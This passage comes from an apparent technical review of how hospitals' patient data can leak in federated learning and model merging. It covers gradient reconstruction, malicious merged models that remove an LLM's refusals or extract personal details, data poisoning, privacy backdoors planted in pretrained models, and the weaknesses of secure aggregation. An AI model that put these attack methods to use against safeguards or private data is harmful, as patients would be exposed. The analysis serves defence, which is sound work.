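| 12 | not tested | 13.55 |

Du and colleagues consider an image unrecognisable once the distance exceeds 0.1, which it did at the second step. When they split the training data into several batches, the distance was about 0.14 after ten batches, whether or not the attacker knew the batch size. They conclude that reconstruction poses a limited threat in practice.

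Fan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They simulated 100 contributors with 200 tissue images each, so twelve steps amounted to one pass over a contributor's data. On their scale, a score between 15 and 20 means most images are recognisable, and a score between 10 and 15 means a small portion are. Three volunteers compared originals with reconstructions at the twelve-step setting and found a strong resemblance in 20.4% of cases, compared with 0.35% for an earlier attack. Images of skin lesions were easier to reconstruct, scoring 22.16 even at a batch size of 64, though with only one local step.

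These results show that twelve steps are not a safe minimum. They are weaker evidence about a hospital that takes a thousand steps, and the scores in the table were still falling at twelve.

Valadi and colleagues made the attacker's task even easier by using one image and one local step and supplying the correct label. They attacked five modern image classifiers at full resolution. The attack recovered some coarse structure and colour from only one, Swin-T, and adding a second image to the batch reduced even that to noise. Three models that locate objects in pictures also resisted the attack when trained in the usual way. Small design choices mattered so much that in an older network, ResNet-18, changing only the order of operations inside each block determined whether the attack worked.

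This is good evidence that gradient matching fails on those particular models, but the study has important limits. It used only one target image per setting. It excluded attackers with learned knowledge of typical images, as well as algebraic attacks, partly because algebraic attacks usually require a tampered model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi have since shown that they do not require one in single-step training. Valadi and colleagues warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low resolutions like those they found vulnerable, so their reassuring results do not extend to hospitals.

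The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement with Fan and colleagues. A blurred picture with the right overall colour can score fairly well when compared pixel by pixel with the original, particularly if all the images in a collection look alike. A recognisable picture may also lack the private detail. When Du and colleagues reconstructed photographs of clocks, they recovered the outlines but not the time, and they lost numbers and text in other pictures. A reconstructed scan might similarly show the organ but not a small lesion.

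The risk also depends on the stage of training. Du and colleagues attacked nine image models throughout 100 rounds and succeeded only in the early rounds. *CENSOR* (2025), which re-tested five attacks, also places most of the danger in the first few passes over the data. The five hospitals skip the most vulnerable phase by starting from a trained public model, but this helps only somewhat. In a first-round test with batches of 32 tissue images, Fan and colleagues scored 17.73 against a pre-trained model and 19.62 against a randomly initialised one.

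### Language models and small add-ons

Institutions that fine-tune a large model often train only a small addition to it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to selected layers. The narrow dimension of these matrices is called the rank. Contributors send only the changes to these matrices, so the aggregator receives far fewer numbers than it would from full fine-tuning.

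A smaller update is consistent with more possible inputs. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), which examines LoRA in image models, describes how an attacker can compensate by using an image generator to limit the search to realistic pictures. But Du and colleagues found that a generator trained on ordinary photographs did badly on unfamiliar textures and styles. Scans of a rare disease might therefore be harder to reconstruct this way, although unusual patients are often the easiest targets for membership inference. A generator can also add plausible details that were never in the patient's scan.

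LoRA gradients can reveal a great deal about the text used in training. *MineGrad* (2026) simulates 100 users who fine-tune language models to classify text, the same type of task as flagging patients for follow-up. Across the datasets and models tested, the reconstructed texts scored at or close to 1 on BLEU and ROUGE-L, two measures of word overlap on which 1 means a perfect match. Reconstructions were better at higher LoRA ranks and worse for longer texts. The experiment used gradients rather than the combined update from a thousand local steps, and its figures apply to a curious aggregator only to the extent that the attack works on a model that has not been tampered with.

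These scores count overlapping words regardless of which words they are. Du and colleagues give the example of "the cat is on the mat" reconstructed as "the cat is on the hat", which is nearly identical but has a different meaning. In a discharge note, one wrong digit would make a telephone number useless without changing the score much, while a reconstruction that is poor overall might still contain the diagnosis. Du and colleagues also note that most attacks on text target classification, whereas language models in practice mostly learn to generate text, which involves an error signal for every word.

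Even with large batches and many steps, an update may reveal which tokens occurred in the training data. The first layer of a language model is a table with a row of numbers for each token. In the formula above, a token that does not occur has an input of 0, so its gradient is 0 and plain gradient descent leaves its row unchanged. If Hospital E trains this table, and the model does not also use it to produce its output, the agency can see which tokens occurred in the notes. If a token is found only in the name of one rare drug, a change in its row would show that the notes mentioned that drug, even after a thousand steps. Freezing the table, as LoRA fine-tuning commonly does, avoids this.

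### Many updates or one task vector

Suppose Hospital E makes eight passes over its 50,000 notes. In federated averaging with one pass per round, the agency receives eight updates, each the sum of 1,000 steps. In one-shot merging, it receives a single task vector that sums all 8,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues observe that federated averaging hides a contributor's intermediate states because the server receives only the weights before and after local training. One-shot merging hides the intermediate states of the entire training run, which should make reconstruction considerably harder. This is an inference from the experiments on local steps, which tested at most twelve.

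Repeated updates also give the agency more evidence to combine. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage accumulated over several rounds among the settings attackers now exploit. In *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated that leakage rises with the number of rounds and falls with batch size, although they measured leakage from sums of updates rather than individual ones.

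How much a set of weights reveals depends more on the number of records and training steps behind it than on which method the hospitals use. If Hospital E fine-tuned on one batch of 16 notes in a single step, its task vector would be a multiple of a gradient, so one-shot merging would offer no extra protection. In federated averaging, the hospitals could agree on a minimum number of notes and steps per update. However, in Fan and colleagues' tests, increasing local training from one step to twelve lowered the model's accuracy from about 90% to 85%.

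One-shot merging still gives the agency Hospital E's finished weights, including anything they have memorised. Federated averaging gives it a comparable set in every round, just after training on the hospital's notes. The agency can try extraction and membership inference on each of the eight versions, and can also try to reconstruct training data from the differences between them.

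## How one contributor can expose another institution's data

Leakage depends partly on how a hospital trains its model, but experiments since 2022 show that it also depends on who else contributes, so Hospital E can't rely on careful training alone to protect its patients. A malicious contributor can make the merged model more likely to output details that Hospital E's weights already hold. If the contributor can interfere before or during Hospital E's training, it can also make those weights hold more patient details.

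### A contributed model that brings out personal details

PhiMM, the attack in *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs*, targets a model that the victim has already finished training. The victim fine-tunes a language model on private text, downloads what appears to be a specialist model from a public platform, and merges the two, giving each a coefficient of one half. The attacker, who built the downloaded model, never sees the victim's weights or the merged weights, and can only type questions into the merged model's chat interface and read the replies.

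Before uploading its model, the attacker trains it to answer a particular request by filling in personal details missing from a passage. The merged model keeps this skill along with the advertised one and can apply it to text that only the victim trained on. In a second version of the attack, the request is to judge whether a text was in the training data.

The researchers tested four models of two to four billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen-2.5-3B. For extraction they used emails from the energy company Enron, cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and AI4Privacy, a collection of short texts with labelled personal details. For membership inference they used two news collections, XSum and AG News, and WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia. With Llama and the Enron emails, the attacker obtained the correct detail in these shares of cases:

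| How the attacker queries the model | Victim's model before merging | After merging with the attacker's model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the text that precedes the detail | 17.4% | 10.9% |
| Asks for the missing detail in an ordinary request | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Uses the request built into the attacker's model | 3.3% | 27.4% |

An auditor who used only the first method would have concluded that merging made the victim safer. When the researchers merged the victim's model with an honest specialist, the attacker's request succeeded in only 3.0% of cases, so merging alone did not cause the rise in the last row. Checking that the contributed model does its advertised job would not have helped either. With a disguised version of the attacker's model, the merged model scored 48.3 on medical questions, compared with 49.2 with the honest specialist, and the request still succeeded in 26.6% of cases.

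The paper's abstract reports average increases of 3.9% for extraction and 17.4% for membership inference. The membership inference figure roughly matches the detailed results, where the average change for the attacker's own request is about 17.3 points on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means always right. The same comparison for extraction gives 12.7 percentage points, and the researchers do not explain how they arrived at 3.9%. An attacker will use whatever works best, so comparing the most successful method before merging with the most successful one afterwards is more informative. That difference averages 4.9 points.

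For membership inference, the increase almost disappears if the attacker can see the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. A standard attack that uses them averaged 76.0 before merging and 76.2 afterwards. The malicious model therefore mainly helps outsiders who see only text, because Hospitals A to D hold the merged weights and can calculate the probabilities themselves.

The extraction figures may overstate how much came from the victim's data. Victim and attacker each trained on half of the same collection, so the attacker's model already contained a good deal of information about Enron. Locations were easiest to recover from the emails and court cases, and gender was easiest to recover from AI4Privacy. A model trained on similar texts can often guess both. The researchers did not test the merged model on comparable emails that neither party had trained on, which would have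 distinguished recall from informed guessing. The attacker also needs the text around the missing detail. Someone who has never seen the discharge note of Hospital E's patient could not use this request to obtain her telephone number.

Another limitation is that the tests covered only small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The attack generally worked better on the larger ones, so models above this range may be more vulnerable. It worked best with TIES, a merging method that drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts between the rest so that the merged model keeps more of each contributor's skills.

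### Removing a model's refusals

In *Merger-as-a-Stealer*, Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker is one of the contributors, which they call "mergers," and knows only a person's name. An honest, trusted third party combines the models' weights and lets the contributors query the merged model without seeing its parameters.

In the main tests, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned each victim's model on 200 pairs of names and email addresses so that it would memorise them, then trained it to refuse requests for personal data. The attacker contributed a model that was trained to comply with such requests and contained none of the victim's email addresses. After merging, most of the refusals disappeared, and the merged model answered using data the victim's model had memorised.

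Across five victim models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, exact matches on addresses from the Enron emails rose from 0–3.5% before merging to 41.5–76% afterwards. On invented personal records, the rate after merging ranged from 12.5% to 88.5%. Under one of the two methods of refusal training, all five models reached about 76% on the Enron addresses despite their different sizes and designs. Lu and colleagues do not explain this similarity. It suggests a ceiling in the data or the scoring, so the 76% figure is weak evidence about the individual models.

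The attacker did not need to know the victims' names in advance. When it trained its model on other invented people, it still recovered 70.5% of the victims' home addresses from one model, compared with 73.5% when it knew the names.

These rates apply to models that have memorised personal data and do not measure how often ordinary training produces such models. They do show that refusals are poor protection for data already in the weights. Lu and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

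Whether the attack works also depends on the merging coefficients. When the attacker's coefficient was below 0.05, the merged model still refused. Above 0.4, the victim's share was too small for the merged model to reproduce the data, and it gave made-up answers. In the successful runs, the victim's coefficient was at least 0.6, and any third model was the unmodified base model. If five hospitals merge with equal coefficients of 0.2, Hospital E's memorised text may be too diluted to recover this way, but these experiments are not enough to be sure. *RogueMerge* (2026) examines a wider range of malicious contributions, including models that make the merged model disclose its operator's confidential instructions, under six merging methods.

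### Poisoned data that makes other records stand out

In joint training, a malicious contributor can affect how strongly the model retains other people's records as it learns them. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with image classifiers. If someone adds mislabeled copies of an ordinary record, the model learns the wrong label for it. The genuine record then conflicts with the copies and becomes an outlier, so its presence has a measurable effect on the model.

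The researchers allowed their membership attack to misidentify one in 1,000 images that had not been used for training. At that error rate, it found 7% of the targeted training images without poisoning and 59% when the attacker had added eight mislabelled copies of each. Among the images that had originally been hardest to detect, the rate rose from 0.1% to 43% with only four copies of each. Knolle and colleagues found that only a small group of patients was highly exposed, but their scores describe models trained without interference. An ordinary patient with a low score may still be exposed if an attacker deliberately targets them.

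The method also helped extract data from a language model, where 64 added sentences reduced the median number of guesses needed to find a six-digit secret from 9,018 to 230.

All these attackers had chosen their targets before training. Tramèr and colleagues also tested one who wanted to expose everybody, in a setting they compare to two or more hospitals training together. Two parties each supplied 12,500 images, and the malicious party gave all of its images the same label. Without poisoning, an attack that correctly identified half of the honest party's images as training data also wrongly identified 24% of unused images as training data. With poisoning, that error rate fell to 3%. In a test with 12,500 unused images, the attack would make 375 false identifications instead of 3,000, alongside 6,250 correct ones.

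The malicious party in that test controlled half the data, more than any of the five hospitals does, and such crude mislabelling would probably show in the model's accuracy. The experiment also trained one model on both datasets instead of averaging separately trained models. Poisoned data could act only through the shared weights in federated averaging, and it could not change what Hospital E's own model had retained in one-shot merging, because that model was finished before the merge.

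*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) later repeated the targeted attack and confirmed the effect, finding that poisoning raised the attacker's advantage by 0.24. It also found a partial remedy. Adding correctly labelled near-copies of the targeted records lowered the advantage to 0.34 below its level without poisoning, because the near-copies make it hard to tell whether one exact record was present. But near-copies of a discharge note would repeat the diagnosis and the drugs, so they offer no obvious protection against an attacker extracting those facts.

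### A tampered starting model

Even with one-shot merging, Hospital E and the other contributors all start from the same model. Before they train, whoever supplies that model can prepare it to capture the contributors' data.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered pretrained image and text models so that fine-tuning wrote individual training records into particular weights. Each altered part, which they call a data trap, responds to very few inputs. When a record activates a trap, the training step changes the trap's weights in proportion to the values in the record, the same effect that lets an aggregator calculate a record from a gradient. The step also switches the trap off, so later steps don't change the stored record. Anyone who has the starting and finished weights can then recover it.

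Feng and Tramèr reconstructed dozens of training examples this way. The traps can survive thousands of training steps, so long local training, which hinders ordinary reconstruction, does not protect against them. An attacker with only query access to the fine-tuned model could still tell with 100% accuracy whether a given record had been used.

Two other attacks from the same period are easier to carry out but give the attacker less. In *Privacy Backdoors*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) tampered with language models and with CLIP, a model that links images and text. After the victim fine-tuned a tampered model, an attacker who could only send queries was significantly better at telling whether a given record was in the fine-tuning data. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024) describes PreCurious, which prepares the starting model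 to overfit quickly on private data but take longer to converge, so that the victim trains on the data for longer.

Feng and Tramèr tested classifiers in which the victim fine-tuned every weight. They left LoRA for future work, so Hospital E should not assume that LoRA is a defence. In their strongest attack, the attacker also read the victim's finished weights. The health agency could do the same, because it receives those weights from every hospital. Hospital A would see only the merged weights, where each trap would probably contain a mixture of records from several hospitals.

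Federated averaging gives contributors another way to expose Hospital E's data, because each contributor's updates influence the weights Hospital E starts from in its next round of training. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which participants sent malicious updates during training to increase leakage.

### What the victim can still do

The most dependable precaution is to keep sensitive details out of training. In both merging attacks, the victims had trained on raw personal data. If Hospital E removes a telephone number from every note before training, no other contributor can make the merged model reproduce it. But a note without identifiers can still reveal a rare diagnosis, and it is still vulnerable to membership inference.

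Training for fewer passes over the notes also helps, because the model memorises less text that an attacker could extract. Hospital E can test its own model for extraction before handing it over. Recovering text from the notes would be a good reason to retrain. Passing the test doesn't rule out more leakage after a malicious merge, because the test covers only the unmerged model.

The hospitals can reduce the risk from the starting model by downloading it from its original publisher and checking that they all have the same file. This would catch a copy that a contributor or the agency had altered, but not tampering by the publisher.

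Hospital E can also limit how much any single record influences training. Tramèr and colleagues did this by capping the error that each record could contribute. A moderate cap removed most of the benefit of targeted poisoning, but the attack on everybody's records still worked. A much stricter cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance but lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%. Even then, poisoning could triple the attack's remaining success at low error rates.

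Differential privacy puts a proven limit on leakage that holds even when other contributors poison the data, but the limit is useful only if it is tight. Developers often choose loose settings because real attacks usually fall well short of the theoretical worst case. Feng and Tramèr came close to that worst case by tampering with the starting model, so a hospital that does not trust its starting model cannot count on attacks falling short.

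## What secure aggregation hides and what it leaves visible

Attacks on individual updates begin when the aggregator reads what one hospital sent. Secure aggregation prevents this by having the five hospitals mask their contributions, so that the health agency can compute the total without seeing any single contribution. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known protocol, originally designed for mobile phones.

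The contributors first agree on a threshold t, the minimum number who must stay until the end. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that if a curious aggregator pools everything it sees with fewer than t contributors, the group learns only what it could have worked out from its own contributions and the sum of all the others. Their proof describes a program that receives only those numbers and imitates every message the group would have seen. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible computation can tell the imitations from the real messages, so the real messages give the group nothing more. If fewer than t contributors remain, the aggregator does not obtain the sum.

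Secure aggregation does not limit what someone can infer from the sum, which the protocol reveals by design, or ensure that the sum is correct. A malicious contributor can send an absurd value or stop the protocol from finishing, and the masking also hides corrupt contributions from anyone who wants to screen them.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 1 for a single weight. All arithmetic is modulo 20, so it wraps round at 20 as a clock does at 12. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask: 5 for A and B, 9 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. In each pair, one hospital adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

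| Hospital | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 and +9 | 18 |
| B | 7 | −5 and +2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | −9 and −2 | 10 (−10 modulo 20) |

The agency adds 18, 4 and 10 to get 32, which is 12 modulo 20. This is the sum of 4, 7 and 1, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

The agency can learn nothing else from the three numbers. The hospitals could hold 0, 12 and 0, for example, because some masks would also turn those values into 18, 4 and 10. For any three values that sum to 12 modulo 20, exactly 20 of the 8,000 possible combinations of masks produce the numbers the agency received. Since the hospitals choose masks at random, every such set of values fits the messages equally well.

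Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning*, note that perfect masking requires wrap-around arithmetic on a finite set of numbers. Model weights are fractions, so the hospitals convert each one to a whole number, for instance by counting in thousandths, and choose a modulus larger than any possible sum. To make each hospital's update count in proportion to its number of notes, they multiply the update by that number before masking it. They also send the number of notes under a mask, and the agency divides the total of the multiplied updates by the total number of notes.

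A model with billions of weights needs billions of masks per pair of hospitals. Each pair can avoid exchanging them by agreeing on a short random seed and expanding it with a pseudorandom generator, which turns the same seed into the same long list of random-looking numbers. The two hospitals can agree on the seed by passing public keys through the agency, without the agency learning it. By Bonawitz and colleagues' formula, five hospitals that send 16-bit values would transmit about 19% more data than without masks. Later work, such as *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, reduces the overhead per participant in very large groups, which matters little for five hospitals.

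### When a hospital drops out

If C loses its connection after agreeing on masks, the agency receives only 18 and 4. They sum to 2 modulo 20, although A and B together hold 11, because the masks A and B share with C, 9 and 2, don't cancel. If A and B reveal those masks, the agency can subtract their sum, 11, from 2 to get −9, which is 11 modulo 20, the correct total.

A or B might also drop out before revealing anything. At the start, each hospital therefore uses Shamir's secret sharing to split the key that generates its masks into pieces, and gives one to every other hospital. Any t pieces can be used to rebuild the key, but fewer than t reveal nothing about it.

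This repair can expose C's value if C's message is only late. When the 10 arrives, the agency already knows both masks, so it can compute 10 + 9 + 2 = 21, which is 1 modulo 20, C's value. A dishonest agency could get the same result by lying that C had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues solve this by giving each hospital a second mask, which it shares with the others only in pieces. If C's own mask is 6, C sends 16 instead of 10. At the end, the other hospitals release their pieces of C's pairwise key if C dropped out, or of C's own mask if its contribution arrived, but never both. An agency that falsely reports that C dropped out can remove the pairwise masks, 9 and 2, but is left with 7, the sum of C's value and C's own mask, which the agency doesn't know.

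Much of the protocol's complexity comes from handling phones that can drop out at any moment. *FederBoost* (2020), a method for training decision trees jointly, uses a much simpler protocol because it assumes that large organisations stay until the end. The five hospitals could make the same assumption and repeat any failed round with fresh masks.

### Adding encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption achieves a similar result by letting someone calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The hospitals encrypt 4, 7 and 1, the agency combines the three ciphertexts into an encryption of 12, and whoever holds the secret key decrypts the total.

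How much is exposed depends largely on who holds the decryption key. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) let the contributors decrypt the total, so the server never sees even the merged update. This is more protection than masking offers. But if every contributor has the same key, any one of them can collude with the server to decrypt everyone's contributions. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) criticises an earlier scheme for this weakness. The usual fix is to split the key so that several contributors must cooperate to decrypt anything, which Liu and colleagues say reduces efficiency somewhat.

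*Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (Yüksel, 2026) reports the drawbacks of encryption in a simulated collaboration to detect heart abnormalities in recordings from 18,869 patients. The collaboration used CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic on fractions. A model trained on the pooled data was 98.5% accurate.

| How the simulated institutions divide the data | Accuracy | Overhead from encryption |
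|---|---|---|
| Different patients, same kinds of data | 97.8% | 30% |
| Different patients, plus one institution with ECG features for all of them | 98.2% | 58% |
| Same patients, different kinds of data | 99.9% | 456% |
| Mixed, with one institution also acting as aggregator and holding the outcomes | 97.1% | 1,200% |

The 30% figure is the relevant one for the five hospitals because they have different patients but the same kind of notes, although a language model is far larger than the models in such tests. The higher figures apply to collaborations between institutions that hold different information about the same people, such as a hospital and an insurer. Yüksel considers the most demanding arrangement too slow for strict real-time training.

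Sharma and colleagues ran a test closer to real conditions. They divided Swedish health records of 660,427 people by county among four sites and trained models to predict heart attacks and heart failure. Outside companies ran two of the sites on their own cloud machines. A small neural network took 10.5 hours without protection and 17.7 hours with encryption. Encryption probably didn't cause most of the extra seven hours, because a version that added noise instead took 17.4 hours. Encrypting and decrypting took about 0.02 seconds per update, or five seconds over 250 rounds. With a simpler model, the encrypted run was slightly faster than the unprotected one.

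The size of the messages may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Sharma and colleagues measured 5.4 megabytes per encrypted update for a network with only 66 parameters. The size per parameter would be smaller for larger models, since an encrypted block has a large minimum size but can hold many numbers. The closest figures for one-shot merging come from *FedHENet* (2026), which combines contributions in a single round. With ten simulated contributors, encryption made each contribution 2.25 times larger and added less than 5% to the computing time.

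Masking and encryption with a split key both keep the health agency from reading Hospital E's contribution, and both are practical for institutions to use. The agency sees only a sum, but that keeps patients safe only if several other assumptions hold. A group of five hospitals can easily violate those assumptions.

### There must be enough contributors

With two hospitals, each can recover the other's contribution by subtracting its own from the merged model. With three, if the total is 12 and hospital A contributed 4, A can work out that B and C together contributed 8, without breaking the protocol or colluding with anyone.

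How well a larger group hides one member is a statistical question, since the contributions of the others act as noise. Elkordy and colleagues bounded the leakage for joint training with one step per round. They measured it as mutual information, the amount by which seeing the sum reduces uncertainty about one contributor's update. In one round,

leakage ≤ c × d / ((N − 1) × B) + (d / 2) × log(N / (N − 1))

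Here N is the number of contributors, B is the batch size, and c depends on how the gradients are distributed. The dimension d is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters. The second term is the information that gets through when the noise is N − 1 times as strong as the signal.

Both parts of the bound are roughly inversely proportional to the number of contributors, so going from a thousand contributors to five raises each of them more than two-hundredfold. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a high value does not prove that anything leaks, but it does not rule out a large leak either.

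In experiments with 2 to 50 simulated contributors and small image collections, the estimated leakage followed the same pattern. With more than 20 contributors and one pass over the local data per round, the sum revealed less than 0.1% of the information in one contributor's data. In one of the two collections, each contributor held 1,000 images, so 0.1% is as much information as a whole image contains. The leaked information may be spread so thinly that nobody could reconstruct an image from it, or it may concern a few unusual images. The measure cannot distinguish between these cases.

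Zhao and colleagues put the typical number of hospitals or data centres in a federation of institutions at five to ten. If the pattern in the formula holds, five contributors leak between four and five times as much per round as twenty.

The bound also assumes that all contributors draw their data from the same distribution. Hospital E's notes differ from the other hospitals' notes, so its update may stand out from the noise that should hide it.

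The obvious fix is to require a minimum number of contributors. In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, each participant refuses to continue unless the list it receives contains at least t names. Hospitals could also agree to limit the size of any one update, which would make E less conspicuous, but they would then learn less from E.

### Contributors must not collude

If A tells the agency its value of 4, the agency knows that B and C hold 8 between them. If B also shares its value of 7, the agency can work out that C's value is 1. No cryptographic protocol can prevent this, because the colluders use only their own numbers and the sum. Elkordy and colleagues extend their bound to collusion by counting only the honest contributors. If three of five hospitals collude, two honest contributors remain and the second term of the bound roughly triples. If four collude, the bound becomes infinite.

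Collusion can also weaken the protocol itself if the aggregator is dishonest. A dishonest agency might tell some hospitals that C had dropped out and others that C was still taking part. It could then collect pieces of both C's pairwise key and C's own mask, and remove every mask from C's contribution. To prevent this, all hospitals sign the list of those still taking part, and none releases any pieces until the list has t signatures.

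An honest hospital signs one list, but a colluding one will sign two contradictory lists. With n hospitals and k colluders, the agency can gather at most n + k signatures, and it needs 2t for two lists. The contributions therefore stay hidden as long as

2t > n + k

and the sum covers at least t − k honest hospitals. Bonawitz and colleagues prove this in an idealised model of the hash function, a standard device in cryptography. For five hospitals, their condition works out as follows.

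| Threshold t | Hospitals that may drop out | Colluders that still leave at least two honest hospitals in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 |

Unlike phones, institutions rarely drop out, so they can set the threshold to five and tolerate more collusion. But any one hospital can then halt a round by leaving, whether through a power cut or on purpose. For general use, Bonawitz and colleagues suggest a threshold just above two-thirds of the participants, which tolerates somewhat less than a third colluding and as many dropping out.

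A dishonest agency may not need real colluders if it can invent participants. It could present Hospital E with four fictitious partners, collect all the pieces of E's keys and read E's contribution. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore assume a trusted directory of public keys in which nobody can register under another party's name. Five hospitals that already know one another can exchange public keys in person, which is far easier than verifying a million phones.

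### Comparing rounds must not isolate anyone

Secure aggregation protects each round separately. If C takes part in one round and misses the next, the agency sees totals of 12 and then 11. If A and B sent the same values both times, C's value must have been 1.

In federated averaging, A and B start each round from a new model, so their updates change somewhat between rounds and the subtraction gives only a rough estimate of C's update. The estimate improves if C is often absent, because the agency can average over many rounds with C and many without. A hospital that withdraws from the project, even to protect its patients, also lets the agency compare totals with and without its update. A dishonest agency could create the same comparison by declaring C absent, as long as the threshold allows for dropouts.

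Even with fixed membership, leakage accumulates in proportion to the number of rounds, both in Elkordy and colleagues' upper bound and in their estimates.

They suggest two ways to slow this accumulation. One is to do more local training between rounds, so that the project needs fewer sums. Federated averaging, which does this, had leaked 0.058% of a contributor's data in total by the time it reached 85% accuracy in recognising handwritten digits. Training with one step per round leaked less in each round, but it needed so many more rounds to reach the same accuracy that it leaked 0.11% in total.

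The other suggestion is to let only some contributors take part in each round. This works for phones but not for five hospitals. If three of the five take part at a time, each hospital contributes to 60% of the rounds but hides among three instead of five. By Elkordy and colleagues' formula, the total bound would rise by between 9% and 20%. Varying the membership would also give the agency the comparisons it needs to isolate one hospital's contribution. A small federation is better off keeping its membership fixed and, where it can, letting hospitals join or leave in groups.

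### Everyone must receive the same model

A dishonest aggregator can defeat secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography. In federated averaging, it also distributes the model from which each hospital trains. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) showed that it can expose one contributor's update by sending different models to different contributors. The agency could give C a normal model, and give A and B a model that makes their updates zero in the part it wants to learn from C. The hospitals then apply their masks correctly, the masks cancel, and the total for that part is 0 + 0 + 1, which is C's value.

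The paper concludes that secure aggregation, as federated learning projects had used it, gives contributors no additional protection against a malicious server, even with a trusted directory of keys. Bonawitz and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it applies to whatever values the participants put in, and the attack works by controlling those values. According to the 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, the attack succeeds regardless of the number of contributors, so recruiting more hospitals would not help.

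The survey recommends checking that all contributors received the same model. Each hospital can compute a fingerprint of the model, a short number that changes if any weight changes. The hospitals can then sign their fingerprints and compare them before training, but they need to exchange them in a way the agency cannot alter. They could also derive their masks from the fingerprint. If the hospitals had different models, their masks would then not cancel, and the agency would obtain only noise.

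Five hospitals can compare the fingerprints of their starting models with almost no effort, which would reveal whether the agency had sent them different models. The comparison does not help if the agency sends the same harmful model to everyone, such as one with data traps, because the fingerprints would still match.

### The sum itself must reveal little

Bonawitz and colleagues illustrate the benefit of their protocol with a phone keyboard. The server may learn from the sum that someone in the group typed a certain word, but not who. This protects individuals when the group is large and its members are similar. But if the word names a drug for a rare disease that only one of the five hospitals treats, the agency knows which hospital's notes contained it.

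In many cases, the attacker doesn't care where a record came from. If each of the five hospitals takes one training step on 16 notes, the average of their gradients is the gradient of a single batch of 80 notes. Secure aggregation then hides each hospital's contribution, but the agency can still try to reconstruct notes from the average, as it could with any batch gradient. The algebraic attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi handled even larger batches of images. It has not been shown to work on clinical notes, but nothing in secure aggregation would stop it.

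Larger batches and longer local training make the sum less revealing. Elkordy and colleagues tested this on small photographs with more than 20 contributors. With one training step per round, raising the batch size from 16 to 256 cut the leakage from about 12% of a batch's information to less than 1%. With a full pass over the local data per round, the same change had a smaller effect, cutting the leakage from 0.8% to 0.3% in one test.

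Whatever the training schedule, the final sum is the merged model, and masking the updates does not protect it against extraction or membership inference. Protecting patients from these attacks requires changing the sum, usually by adding noise.

### What carries over to one-shot merging

The hospitals can use the same protocol to merge finished models. Each multiplies its task vector by the agreed coefficient, converts the result to whole numbers and masks it. The agency adds the five contributions to the starting weights and publishes the merged model. Anyone who has both the starting model and the merged one can recover the sum of the contributions by subtracting the starting weights from the merged weights.

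One-shot merging avoids two problems of federated averaging. The hospitals release one sum instead of many, and the agency cannot send out manipulated models between rounds. The supplier of the starting model could still give different copies to different hospitals, but comparing the copies' fingerprints once would reveal this.

In a group of two, however, one-shot merging exposes more. Hospital A can subtract its own task vector, divide the remainder by Hospital B's coefficient, and add the result to the starting weights. This recovers B's complete fine-tuned model, apart from rounding errors, and A can then attempt extraction and membership inference on it for as long as it likes.

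Repeated merges are also more dangerous than repeated training rounds, because the finished models don't change between merges, so no changes in the other hospitals' updates obscure what one hospital contributed. If the hospitals merge A, B and C and later release a version without C, subtracting the new sum from the old one gives exactly C's contribution. With sums of 12 and 11, for example, C contributed 1. Removing a hospital that has withdrawn would therefore let anyone who kept the old version recover that hospital's task vector.

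Searching for good coefficients has the same effect. If the agency obtains one merge with equal coefficients that sums to 12, and another in which A counts double that sums to 16, A's value must be 4. With five hospitals, five sufficiently different merges would reveal all five task vectors. The hospitals should therefore fix the coefficients before merging, or test candidate merges without revealing their weights to the agency or any hospital.

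Secure aggregation also restricts the choice of merging method. It computes sums, which are enough for averaging and task arithmetic. Methods such as TIES have to compare the individual contributions weight by weight, which a sum does not reveal. General secure computation could run these methods without revealing the inputs, but Bonawitz and colleagues found that it required too much communication to be workable for phones. Five hospitals with fast network connections might accept that much communication for a single merge.

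Secure aggregation offers no protection for models assembled from experts, because nobody adds the contributions together. Any protection for Hospital E's patients must come from how the hospital trained its expert.

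## What differential privacy guarantees, and for whom

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's contribution but, as Elkordy and colleagues point out, puts no formal limit on what the sum of the contributions reveals. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, provides such a limit. Their definition compares two runs of the same computation, one with a given record in the data and one without it, and requires every possible result to be almost equally likely in both. The computation must therefore involve chance, so private training adds random noise.

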